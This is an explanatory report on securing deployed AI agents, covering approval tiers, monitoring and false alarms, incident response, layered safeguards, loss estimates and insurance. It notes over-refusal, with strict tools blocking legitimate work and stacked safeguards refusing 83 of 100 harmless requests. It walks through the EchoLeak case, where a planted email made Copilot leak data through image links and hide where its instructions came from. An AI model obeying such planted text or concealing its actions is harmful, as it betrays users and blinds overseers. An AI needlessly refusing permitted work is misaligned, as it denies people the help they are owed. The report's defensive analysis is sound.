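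Tallam and Miller suggest sorting an agent's actions into three groups. The agent could read harmless data without asking, request a quick confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and need stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. In the email example, the assistant might ask only before writing to someone new. If it asks twice a day instead of 50 times, the worker checks about 500 requests in a working year rather than 12,500.

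When an assistant asks a person to approve an action, the software should show the recipient, the amount and the attachments taken directly from the pending action, because a hijacked assistant that writes its own description can call a theft "sending the usual monthly report". The software should also show the full email address, because an attacker can choose a display name that looks like a supplier's.

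Strict limits can also drive people to unsafe alternatives. An employee whose assistant completes only a third of its tasks may copy confidential messages into a chatbot the company doesn't control. When a company compares a strict design with a looser one, it should consider what employees will do when the approved tool refuses a task. A narrow tool that reliably handles expense claims may be safer in practice than a general assistant that keeps blocking legitimate work.

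Some requests are difficult for a person to judge even with plenty of time. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads online advice to install a software package. The package looks relevant but is malicious. Programmers often follow such advice without checking it, so asking one to approve the installation may add little protection. A company could instead permit only packages its security staff have examined, though programmers would sometimes have to wait for a new one.

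## Monitoring for attacks and responding to them

Limits on an AI agent still leave it some room to do harm. Even with a $500 limit, the shop's refund agent can pay fraudsters $500 at a time, and the total loss depends on how soon the shop notices. A fraudster who collects ten such refunds a day gets $5,000 if the shop stops the payments after a day, and $150,000 if it takes a month.

Monitoring means recording and examining a system's use after release to detect attacks and failures. It also makes up for a weakness of testing before release, which is that an attacker can stay hidden until a system has passed its tests. Singh's proof of this weakness applies only if nobody acts on what happens after release.

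### From a record to a decision

A good record lets investigators reconstruct an attack. For each email, the shop should keep the text, the sender's address, the agent's standing instructions at the time, the model version and the agent's reply. It should also keep every tool call (a request the agent makes to other software, such as "refund order 4711, $480"), along with the identities of the customer, the agent and anyone who approved the payment. Investigators need the tool calls to link a deceptive email to the payment it caused.

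Ordinary software should write this log, and the agent shouldn't have permission to change or delete it.

In practice, the record is often scattered. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected complaints about this in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers. The shop's mail provider may have the email, the model's developer may have the prompt and reply, and a payment company may have the record of the refund. Unless the shop's software attaches the same reference number to every step, staff have to match these records by time and amount. Employers have no record of some AI use because employees use AI services through their personal accounts.

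Nobody can read the whole record, so software screens it first. The simplest screen is a fixed rule, such as flagging a second refund to the same card within a week. A classifier can score each email by how closely it resembles known attacks. Software can also compare accounts, and might find the same odd paragraph in emails from 40 customers, even if no single email looks suspicious alone.

The person who then reviews the alerts needs the authority to act on them. If the employee on the night shift can only email a manager, the agent will keep paying refunds until morning. The shop could let its software hold any flagged refund, let any reviewer switch off refunds for up to a day, and let only a manager close customers' accounts. The first two measures are easy to undo, so a mistake does little harm. Many organisations don't seem to have settled this. One participant in the NIST workshops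 said it was unclear what the plan is once monitoring detects an anomaly.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an AI service receives a million requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of other requests. It would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day, and only about 0.2% of its alerts would be attacks. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each alert would find one attack about every 25 hours of work.

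When attacks are rare, even a small error rate on ordinary requests produces far more false alarms than real ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary request in 100,000, which is 1/500 of its current rate. Even at the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's final classifiers, the service would have about 500 false alarms a day.

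A second stage greatly reduces the number of false alarms that reach reviewers. If a slower, more capable model re-examines the roughly 5,010 alerts, passes on 90% of the real attacks and discards 98% of the false alarms, reviewers receive about 109 alerts, of which nine are attacks. The second model handles only one request in 200, so even if it costs 50 times as much per request as the first detector, it adds about 25% to the cost of screening.

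The service can also screen accounts rather than single requests. Suppose 100,000 accounts each send ten requests a day, and all ten attacks come from one account. The service alerts a reviewer only if the detector flags at least three of an account's ten requests. The attacker's account is almost certain to reach three. If false alarms are independent, an ordinary account has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching three, so the reviewer would be alerted to about 1.5 innocent accounts each day.

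| Method | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.9 requests | 5,000 requests | 0.2% | 250 hours |
| Detector and second stage | 8.9 requests | 100 requests | 8% | 5.4 hours |
| Three flags on one account | 1 account | 1.5 accounts | 41% | 1.2 hours |

These figures are invented, and the last two rows are optimistic. The second model may wrongly flag the same odd but harmless requests as the first. If it discards only 80% of the false alarms, 1,000 remain, and fewer than 1% of the alerts are real. False alarms also cluster by account, because some users, such as crime novelists and security researchers, send suspicious requests every day. If one account in 1,000 belongs to such a user, the service gets about 100 false alarms a day from them. That is far fewer than 5,000, and reviewers can learn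 to recognise these users.

An attacker can avoid the account screen by using several accounts, as with a query limit. The screen also reacts late, since the first two attacks do not trigger it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no account, so a company can group messages by where they come from instead. If 200 employees receive emails from different senders that all link to the same unfamiliar website, the website is worth checking.

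### What Tramèr proved about detection

A much better detector would also solve the problem, but Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for one kind of attack, building such a detector is not much easier than making a model resist the attack. Researchers had long assumed that detection was easier because a detector can reject anything suspicious, whereas a classifier has to find the right answer.

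The proof concerns evasion attacks, such as small changes to a picture's pixels, and needs a way to measure the distance between two pictures. Its detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. Such a detector is robust up to a distance d if it classifies the original picture correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within d. Tramèr showed that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an input and correctly classifies every altered version within d/2.

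Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a stop sign by at most d/2. The new classifier first runs the detector on the altered picture. If the detector accepts the picture, the detector's label is correct and the classifier uses it. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all pictures within d/2 of the altered one until it finds one the detector accepts. The search always succeeds, because the original is within that distance and the detector accepts it. The picture it finds is at most d/2 + d/2, or d, from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly, as a stop sign.

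Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to d/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust up to d, although this detector may reject a few unaltered pictures. In principle, then, a system that can reject inputs can withstand changes up to about twice as large as one that must classify every input.

The search would take far too long on any real computer, so nobody can use the proof to build a practical classifier. Tramèr used it to check other researchers' claims. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector reportedly achieved 75% accuracy against changes of up to 2.9 on a standard measure of distance. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, but the best classifier at the time achieved only 30%. It is much more likely that the detector's tests were too easy than that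 its inventors had made a breakthrough without noticing. Most of the 14 teams had tried only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

The theorem doesn't cover prompt injection or jailbreaks, because an attacker who writes an email from scratch doesn't have to stay close to any original. This gives the attacker more freedom, so the gap in the theorem's coverage is no reason to trust detectors more. The theorem also assumes that the detector examines each input alone. It doesn't account for a monitor that also uses information about what else an account has sent, or what the agent did after reading an email.

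### Watching actions instead of words

An attacker can word a hidden instruction in many ways, but usually wants one of a few results, such as a payment or a copy of some data. The shop can therefore check each refund without deciding whether the email behind it was an attack. Even if a fraudster has fooled the model, ordinary software can block the refund unless the order exists, the customer paid at least the amount being refunded, the money is going back to the card used for the order, and nobody has already refunded it.

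Attacks also make up a larger share of actions than of messages. Suppose 40 of the shop's 30,000 refunds a year are fraudulent. If a detector as accurate as the one above checked refunds, it would raise about 40 real alerts and 150 false ones, so about one alert in five would be real, instead of one in 500.

A company can also set traps. For example, the hospital could add an invented patient's record to its database. No treatment requires that record, so if an agent opens it while preparing someone else's prescription, something has gone wrong, whatever the agent was reading at the time.

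Monitoring actions fails when the system's words do the harm. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous as soon as the user has read them, and no later action inside the system reveals the attack. Likewise, a worker who pays the wrong supplier because of a misleading summary appears to be acting normally. Monitoring also misses attacks that stay within an agent's usual behaviour, such as when a fraudster asks for a refund on a real order by claiming the parcel never came, though that fraud would probably work on a human employee too.

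### EchoLeak, from discovery to repair

A weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how an attack can get past several filters that look for particular forms of text. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in a case study of the same name.

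The email was worded like an ordinary request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections didn't flag it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the hidden instructions. As in the earlier example with the invoice number, Copilot put confidential data into the web address of a picture that the employee's program would load without a click. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links to outside websites but missed links written in a less common format.

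The last barrier was a list of websites from which the program could load pictures. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request, so the attacker could send the data through it. The email also told Copilot not to mention where its instructions came from, and the employee would have noticed a broken picture at most.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Security builds a working attack and reports it privately to Microsoft |
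| April | Microsoft's first repairs are under way |
| May | Microsoft completes the repair on its own servers, so customers need do nothing |
| 11 June | The official advisory appears, and Aim Security describes the attack publicly |

Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak attack, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone else had used it. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate it when they call it the first known case of an attacker turning prompt injection into actual data theft from a product in use. The basic method wasn't new. Willison (2025) wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products, though in those the victim had to click on a link. Even so, Microsoft took around five months to fix the vulnerability, according to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

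During those months, customers couldn't protect themselves against a weakness they hadn't heard of. To check in June whether anyone had stolen its data, a company needed logs going back at least to January. If it deleted its logs after 30 days, it had to rely on what Microsoft told it.

### What to do after an attack

Suppose an employee of the shop notices on Monday morning that five refunds have gone to the same card. The employee should first contain the attack by blocking the agent's refund tool but, if possible, leave the agent itself running, because shutting it down may erase the evidence in its working memory. The planted text may still be in the mailbox or in notes the agent has stored. If the shop restarts the agent without finding and isolating that text, the attack may start again.

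Next, the shop should cancel the agent's credentials and issue new ones, since an attacker who controlled the agent may have copied any password or key it could read. This is quicker if the agent has its own identity.

The shop also needs to save the emails, the tool calls, the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model so that investigators can replay an attack. Replaying an attack is harder with an AI agent than with ordinary software, because the same input can produce different results. If an attack works one time in five, a single replay will fail 80% of the time, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the email was harmless. An investigator would need 14 replays to have at least a 95% chance of seeing such an attack succeed.

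After repairing the weakness, the shop should replay the attack again before it restores refunds. By the 3/n rule, 300 replays without a success put the attack's success rate below 1%, but only for that exact email, so the shop should also try reworded versions.

Finally, the shop has to inform customers whose addresses leaked, so that they can protect themselves, and the model's developer and other shops, so that they can block the same email. Timing matters because a public description helps attackers until the repair is ready. Aim Security kept EchoLeak private until Microsoft had fixed it, which was probably right, although it meant customers didn't know about the flaw until then.

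In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a similar sequence in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices run from preparation and detection through response and recovery to reporting. They deal with agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker, so the order of the steps is more useful here than the details. One practice is to check and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work, which a shop under pressure to clear a backlog of refunds could easily skip.

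### Why a model is hard to patch

Flaws in a language model are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, where programmers can usually find the faulty lines, rewrite them and release a new version. A model's behaviour results from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and nobody can identify the ones that made it follow the instructions in a particular email. The developer can train the model further on examples of the attack, but reworded versions may still work, and the training may make the model refuse harmless requests or change its behaviour in other ways. The developer therefore has to test the whole model again. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't recall the old copies.

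Organisations often repair the software around the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes to Copilot included removing the less common links and embedded pictures from incoming emails and, reportedly, adding an option to exclude outside emails from some searches. These changes block the route by which the data left, but they don't stop the model from following planted instructions, so an attacker who finds another way to get data out could use the same method.

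A filter is quicker to update than the model it protects. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter improves after its operator has seen one successful example of each kind of jailbreak. The six kinds included requests in code and long conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. For each kind, a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of the example that made other harmful requests. The researchers then trained the filter to tell these imitations from harmless queries.

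On average across three models, the updated filter cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by a factor of more than 240. For variants it hadn't encountered, such as Morse code instead of a simple letter cipher, the factor was more than 15. When the filter trained without the imitations, attacks of both sorts still succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set. Refusals of harmless queries barely rose, partly because the researchers trained and tested the filter on similar queries.

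The experiment was easier for the defender than a real attack would be. The researchers chose the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the updated filter to find a way around it. They also assumed that somebody would recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the difficult part with 5,000 false alarms a day.

The study dates from November 2024 and used models that are now old. Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic's redesigned classifiers were probably harder to break than their predecessors, but the redesign took far longer than the updates Peng and colleagues had in mind. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat detectors trained on many known attacks. In 2026, Kurakin and colleagues found that attacking agents also improved when they could reuse earlier successes. Quick updates are worth making, as NIST also argues from Vassilev's theorem, but the 240-fold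 improvement is unlikely to last once attackers respond.

### Testing again and again

A shop that uses an AI model should rerun its collection of known attacks every night, not only before a release, because the model's developer may update it at other times. The collection should include each newly observed attack. If an attack that failed on Tuesday works on Wednesday, the shop learns this within a day and knows which update to suspect.

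The monitoring needs tests too. The shop's staff could send the agent harmless imitation attacks at random times, without warning the reviewers, and measure how many raise an alert and how long it takes for someone to act. If 16 of 20 raise an alert, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The result also applies only to attacks the staff thought of. The response time is often the more useful measurement, because an alert raised within a minute doesn't help much if no one reviews it until Monday.

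### Who is responsible

When an insurer's AI assistant reveals a customer's file, several parties each hold part of the explanation. The developer knows how the model was behaving for other clients that day, but can't inspect the insurer's database permissions. The insurer can see the assistant's tool calls, but not the scores the developer's filters gave the message. The customer has only an odd reply. Each may assume that another is already dealing with the incident.

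This problem is unresolved. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other groups. On 2 November it published the findings as Internal Report 8621, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's announcement of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work. It also lists monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and helping developers prepare. NIST plans to update its general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025).

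*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes that NIST write separate recommendations for attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, and for harm that arises through misuse or malfunction. The distinction makes sense for specialists, but the person who receives the first alert often can't apply it. An agent that refunds the wrong order may have followed a planted instruction or made a mistake, and it may take days to find out which. The first steps, blocking payments and saving the evidence, should therefore be the same in both cases.

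Organisations can use the roles and ready-made procedures in the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. But Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data and cybersecurity, writes in *Thought for the week* (2026) that few organisations have updated their response plans to cover AI. This is one lawyer's impression rather than a survey finding, though it fits what participants told NIST.

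Until official guidance sets out how developers and deployers should divide responsibility for handling attacks, a deployer can settle much of this by contract. An insurer, for example, could require the developer to report any relevant attack within 24 hours, keep its logs for a year, and name someone who can switch off the service at night. In return, the insurer could promise to send the developer the text of attacks it detects. A small company may have little power to negotiate such terms, in which case it should assume it will have to detect attacks itself.

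Duties to the government are also unsettled in the US. In October 2026, the White House's AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). The task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. At the end of November, it was still considering how developers and critical infrastructure operators should share such information (THE Journal, *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting*, 2026).

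A formal report to an authority also serves a different purpose from sharing information with other companies. The report lets the authority check what happened and who was harmed, while another insurer mainly needs to get the text of the attack quickly. Companies have reasons to withhold both. Rao and colleagues found that participants complained of few incentives to report incidents, and that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent.

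### Privacy, cost and delay

Monitoring an AI system means that somebody may read what people write to it. In the earlier example, reviewers who checked every alert from the single detector would read about 1.8 million innocent requests a year, many of which may be sensitive. A patient who knows that hospital staff might read a question about addiction may decide not to ask it. The second stage cuts the number of innocent requests that reviewers read to about 36,500 a year, so reducing false alarms protects privacy as well as saving time.

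The log is also a target. If the hospital keeps every prompt for a year, an intruder who reaches the log may find the same medical details that the access controls protect in the main database. Keeping less reduces this risk but makes later investigations harder, as EchoLeak shows. A reasonable compromise would be to keep tool calls and identities for a year, delete the text of most messages after a month, and keep the text of flagged messages longer. A year later, the hospital could still see which records the agent had opened, but it often couldn't tell why the agent had opened them.

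Some tools report only summaries, for example that questions about opioids doubled in March. This protects individuals, but a summary can easily hide ten attacks among a million requests. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who describe this as a trade-off between privacy and detail.

At $40 an hour, reviewing all the alerts from the single detector would also cost about $10,000 a day, compared with about $220 for those left after the second stage. Rao and colleagues report that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that qualified staff can be hard to find. A small shop that can't afford a night shift could have its software switch off refunds between midnight and eight, when nobody would be there to respond to an alert.

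The most serious limitation is delay. Monitoring can reduce how often an attack succeeds, but it usually can't undo the first success. The shop can absorb a few $500 refunds while it responds, but even one fatal overdose is unacceptable. If an alert reaches the pharmacist after ten minutes and the nurse gives the drug after five, monitoring can protect only later patients. Peng and colleagues likewise warn against relying on quick updates alone where a single harmful output can do great damage.

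An organisation can sometimes gain time by delaying the action. If the shop holds every refund for 24 hours, its reviewers have a day to cancel a fraudulent one, but honest customers also wait a day longer for their money. The hospital can't hold an urgent antibiotic for a day, so for such orders it has to depend on the pharmacist's approval and the fixed maximum dose, which work before the patient receives the drug.

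## Combining the measures and deciding whether to deploy

An organisation that has tested its AI system, limited what the system can access and set up monitoring still has to decide whether to deploy it. To decide, it needs to know how much protection the measures provide together, which can be much less than their separate results suggest.

### What a layer is worth

Suppose three barriers stand between an attacker and a company's data, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If they share a weakness and miss almost all the same attacks, nearly 10% get through, and the second and third barriers add almost nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers of defence but nobody says how much a layer is worth.

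If two barriers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each misses 10%, the share that gets past both is 1% + ρ × 9%. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% that would get past independent barriers.

Even a small weakness shared by all the filters can let many more attacks through. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If they failed independently, 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. If one attack in 20 is in a language that none of them can process, and they otherwise fail independently, about 5% get past all three, which is 50 times as many. This assumes that attackers keep sending the same mix of attacks, but once they notice the gap, they can write every attack in that language.

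### Safeguards that failed together

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards around a small language model, individually and then together. They included a filter for unnatural-looking text, a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a second model that classifies prompts and replies. An attack program with information about which safeguards were in place tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

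The classifier cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%, and adding the other six safeguards brought no measurable improvement. The best of those six let through 65% of attacks on its own. In separate tests, 47% of attacks succeeded against every one of the six, so someone relying on those tests would have expected about 47% to succeed against the six combined, but 57% did. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than the stronger of its two safeguards alone.

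The overlap seems to arise because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, not because the safeguards are similar. When the researchers ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, both runs succeeded on many of the same requests, and no pair of safeguards overlapped measurably more than those two runs did. Filters from different suppliers may therefore be less independent than a company hopes, because they all protect the same model.

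Layering safeguards also increases the number of legitimate requests that are refused. The seven safeguards together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused on its own.

The main model in this study dates from 2023 and is easy to attack, and several of the safeguards blocked almost nothing, so the results provide little evidence about combinations of strong safeguards. How well the classifier worked also depended on the attacker. A different attack program, with a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded against it 19% of the time.

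In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), layered defences reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate against a model from 74.3% to 45.0%. But fixed attacks succeeded only 9.7% of the time against the same defences.

Organisations will probably get more protection from combining different kinds of barriers than from using several of the same kind. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a combination of defences that all relied on the model still leaked secrets, although its worst leak scored only 0.10 for severity, compared with 0.9 or more for each defence alone. The defence that used ordinary program code leaked nothing in these tests, even without another layer.

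### The refund agent with its controls

The shop's refund agent started with an expected loss of $200,000 a year, and the shop will tolerate at most $20,000. If a better model halves the attackers' success rate, the expected loss falls to 2,000 × 0.01 × $5,000, or $100,000, which is still five times the limit.

Capping automatic refunds at $200 reduces the loss far more. With the original model, the loss falls to 2,000 × 0.02 × $200, or $8,000. Staff handle larger refunds, and these figures exclude any fraud they miss.

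However, the $8,000 depends on the 2% success rate. If attackers find a text that works half the time, the loss returns to 2,000 × 0.5 × $200, or $200,000. So the shop adds an automatic halt, in which ordinary software totals the day's refunds and switches off the agent's payments once they are $4,000 above normal. If attackers trigger the halt three times a year, and staff repair the weakness each time before restarting the agent, the shop loses $12,000 a year, whatever the success rate.

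| Controls | 2% of attacks succeed | 50% succeed, in three bursts | 50% succeed, spread over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| $200 cap | $8,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $200 cap and automatic halt | $8,000 | $12,000 | $200,000 |

The measures are weakest against an attacker who stays below the halt's trigger, as the last column shows. A thousand fraudulent refunds of $200, spread evenly over the year, cost the shop about $550 a day. The shop can't set the trigger that low, because an ordinary busy day would trip it.

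Random checks work better against a slow attacker. Suppose staff examine one refund in 50 after the agent has paid it. With 30,000 refunds a year and a minute per check, the checks take ten hours a year. If staff recognise every fraud they examine, they will find the first one after 50 fraudulent refunds on average, by which time the shop has lost $10,000. If they recognise only half, the average loss doubles to $20,000, the most the board will tolerate.

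The halt also gives attackers a way to hurt the shop without robbing it. They could trigger the halt on purpose in the week before Christmas, and honest customers would have to wait for their money.

Whether $12,000 is low enough depends on how the board worded its limit. It is low enough if the board limited the average annual loss to $20,000. But the board may instead allow at most a 5% chance of losing more than $20,000 in a year. If episodes occur independently and average three a year, there is about an 8% chance of six or more, which would cost at least $24,000. The shop could meet this second limit by lowering the trigger to $3,000, which reduces the chance of losing more than $20,000 to about 3%.

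### Avoid, reduce, transfer or accept

The shop will probably avoid some risks, reduce or transfer others, and accept what remains. It avoids one risk to customers' privacy by never giving the agent access to other customers' records. It reduces refund fraud with the cap, the halt and the random checks. It might buy insurance against a rare large loss, such as one in a month when the halt is broken. It then accepts the remaining expected loss of $12,000.

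A risk within the tolerance may still not be worth taking. If the agent saves $30,000 a year in staff time and the controls cost $10,000 a year to run, the shop gains $8,000 a year after the expected loss. The board could reasonably decide that this gain is too small to justify launching.

The shop could also launch in stages, for example by letting the agent handle 5% of refund requests for the first two months. This limits the damage from a mistake in the estimates and gives the staff practice with the alerts. The early stages provide weaker evidence about attackers, who may not notice the agent, or may wait to attack, until it handles everyone's refunds.

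A company with several AI systems also has to add up their risks, because the total can exceed the company's tolerance even when each system is within its own limit. Suppose ten shops in a chain use the same agent, and each expects to lose $12,000 a year to attacks. The chain expects to lose $120,000, and much of that loss may come in the same week, because an email that fools the agent in one shop will probably fool it in the others.

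NIST is revising its guidance on this problem. Witte's October draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (2026), explains how to combine lists of technology risks from each part of an organisation into an overall picture for its leaders. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the draft covers AI, cybersecurity, privacy and suppliers, and aims to express these risks in financial and other terms so that executives can compare them with non-technical risks. Comments close on 7 December.

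### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurance for AI losses became less certain during 2026. In January, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard insurance policy forms, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. These policies cover a business that injures other people or damages their property. According to the legal blog Policyholder Pulse, the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise from generative AI.

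The exclusions are optional, but insurers' interest in them is growing. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) quoted a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use them. Some insurers use broader "absolute" exclusions, which the law firm Lathrop GPM describes as removing all cover if the use or development of AI is involved.

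Other kinds of policy may still pay. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, writes that cyber or property insurance may cover a business interruption involving AI, and that cyber insurance or insurance against faulty technology services may cover some privacy losses. Whether they do depends on the wording of each policy and sometimes on a court's ruling.

The ISO exclusions make little difference to the shop's refund losses, because a stolen refund isn't an injury or damage to someone else's property. They matter more to a business whose manipulated system could hurt somebody. For refund losses, the shop needs to check its cyber and crime policies. If one of them covers payments that a fraudster tricks an employee into making, the shop should ask the insurer in writing whether it also covers payments made by a manipulated AI agent.

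The shop should also check how much of each loss it has to bear itself. If the policy pays only for losses above $10,000 per incident, it will pay nothing for a $4,000 loss. That may be fine, since the shop can afford small losses and mainly needs protection from large ones.

Fenwick, also a law firm, compares the situation to the early years of cyber insurance. Traditional policies didn't mention cyber losses, so it was unclear whether they covered them. Insurers then added exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. Separate AI cover may well become common in the same way, but a company that deploys an agent in the meantime could be uninsured if its old policy no longer covers the loss and it hasn't bought a new one.

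### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The shop's main claim might be that fraudulent automatic refunds will cost at most $20,000 in an average year. It would then support that claim with narrower ones.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
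|---|---|---|
| The agent can't pay more than $200 at a time | An inspection of the payment software | Someone connects the agent to a second payment system |
| Payments stop when refunds are $4,000 above normal | Monthly drills | An attacker stays below the trigger |
| Attackers manage three episodes a year on average | The staff's estimate | Someone publishes a working attack |
| Staff repair the weakness before restarting the agent | A written procedure | Staff skip it to clear a backlog |

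Writing the argument down lets other people find its weak points. Here the third claim is the weakest, because it is supported only by a guess. The argument as a whole is also less certain than each of its claims. If the four claims are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

An assurance case can mislead when its writers set out to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, for example, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise, and having one probably made people less likely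 to look for the fault.

This mistake is easier to make with AI systems, because they can produce a lot of reassuring evidence that is accurate but irrelevant. One defence in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* leaked secrets in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds, but in 3.8% over 277 rounds. An assurance case that cited only the shorter test would have been accurate but would have omitted the higher leak rate.

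The shop can reduce the danger by asking someone who doesn't benefit from the launch to argue that the agent is unsafe, and by including the strongest objections in the document. The shop should also state when the case expires, for example after a fourth episode within a year. Neither step guarantees a sound argument. An outside reviewer may know less about the system than its builders, and may soften their objections in the hope of being hired again.

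### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

Most organisations already have a procedure for managing cybersecurity, and a separate one for AI would duplicate much of it. NIST's Cyber AI Profile is meant to fit AI into the existing procedure. It goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, such as "Risk responses are chosen, prioritized, planned, tracked, and communicated", and adds advice where AI makes a difference. It covers three areas, which are protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. In each area, it gives every outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational).

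The table shows how the shop could use some entries from the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025).

| Outcome in the general framework | What the draft adds for AI | The shop's version |
|---|---|---|
| Set and maintain the risk tolerance | Include risks specific to AI, and reassess the tolerance often | The $20,000 limit and its next review date |
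| Assign responsibilities | Make a human responsible for what an AI system does | The manager who answers for the agent's refunds |
| Manage and record changes | Even small changes can have effects that nobody can predict without testing | New tests after every model update |
| Choose and track risk responses | For protecting AI systems, nothing beyond standard practice | The cap, the halt, the random checks and the insurance |

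The profile is a useful checklist, particularly for a security team that might otherwise treat the agent as ordinary software. It helps much less with the decision to deploy. It doesn't explain how to turn a test result into an expected loss or how much risk to accept, and its entry on choosing a response has no specific advice for protecting AI systems. The draft profile does suggest defining conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy, which is what the shop's halt does, but only in its advice on using AI for defence. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that setting the priorities is "a subjective exercise".

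As of November 2026, the December 2025 preliminary draft was still the only one. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists three working sessions from April and May. The project's new name follows the September executive order on "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have applied the order unevenly. NIST's page still uses the old title for the draft, so anyone looking for the next version should search for both names.

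### What organisations do in practice

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The study predates chatbots and agents, so it's useful mainly as a starting point.

More organisations now assess the security of AI tools before deploying them. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, a survey of about 800 people, 64% said their organisation had a process for doing this, up from 37% the year before. This is probably a real improvement, although different people answered each time, and a process could be as basic as checking a chatbot against a list of keywords, as one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees did.

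IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% can't show whether access controls help without the equivalent figure for organisations that had no AI breach. If that figure were also 97%, there would be no connection between lacking the controls and having an AI breach. The 13% doesn't apply to organisations in general, because every organisation in the study had suffered a data breach.

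### Whether formal risk management reduces losses

There is very little evidence that formal risk management reduces losses from attacks on AI. None of these surveys compares losses at organisations that set a risk tolerance, keep a list of risks and write assurance cases with losses at similar organisations that don't. Megas and colleagues based NIST's advice on published literature, expert judgement and discussions with interested groups rather than on measured losses.

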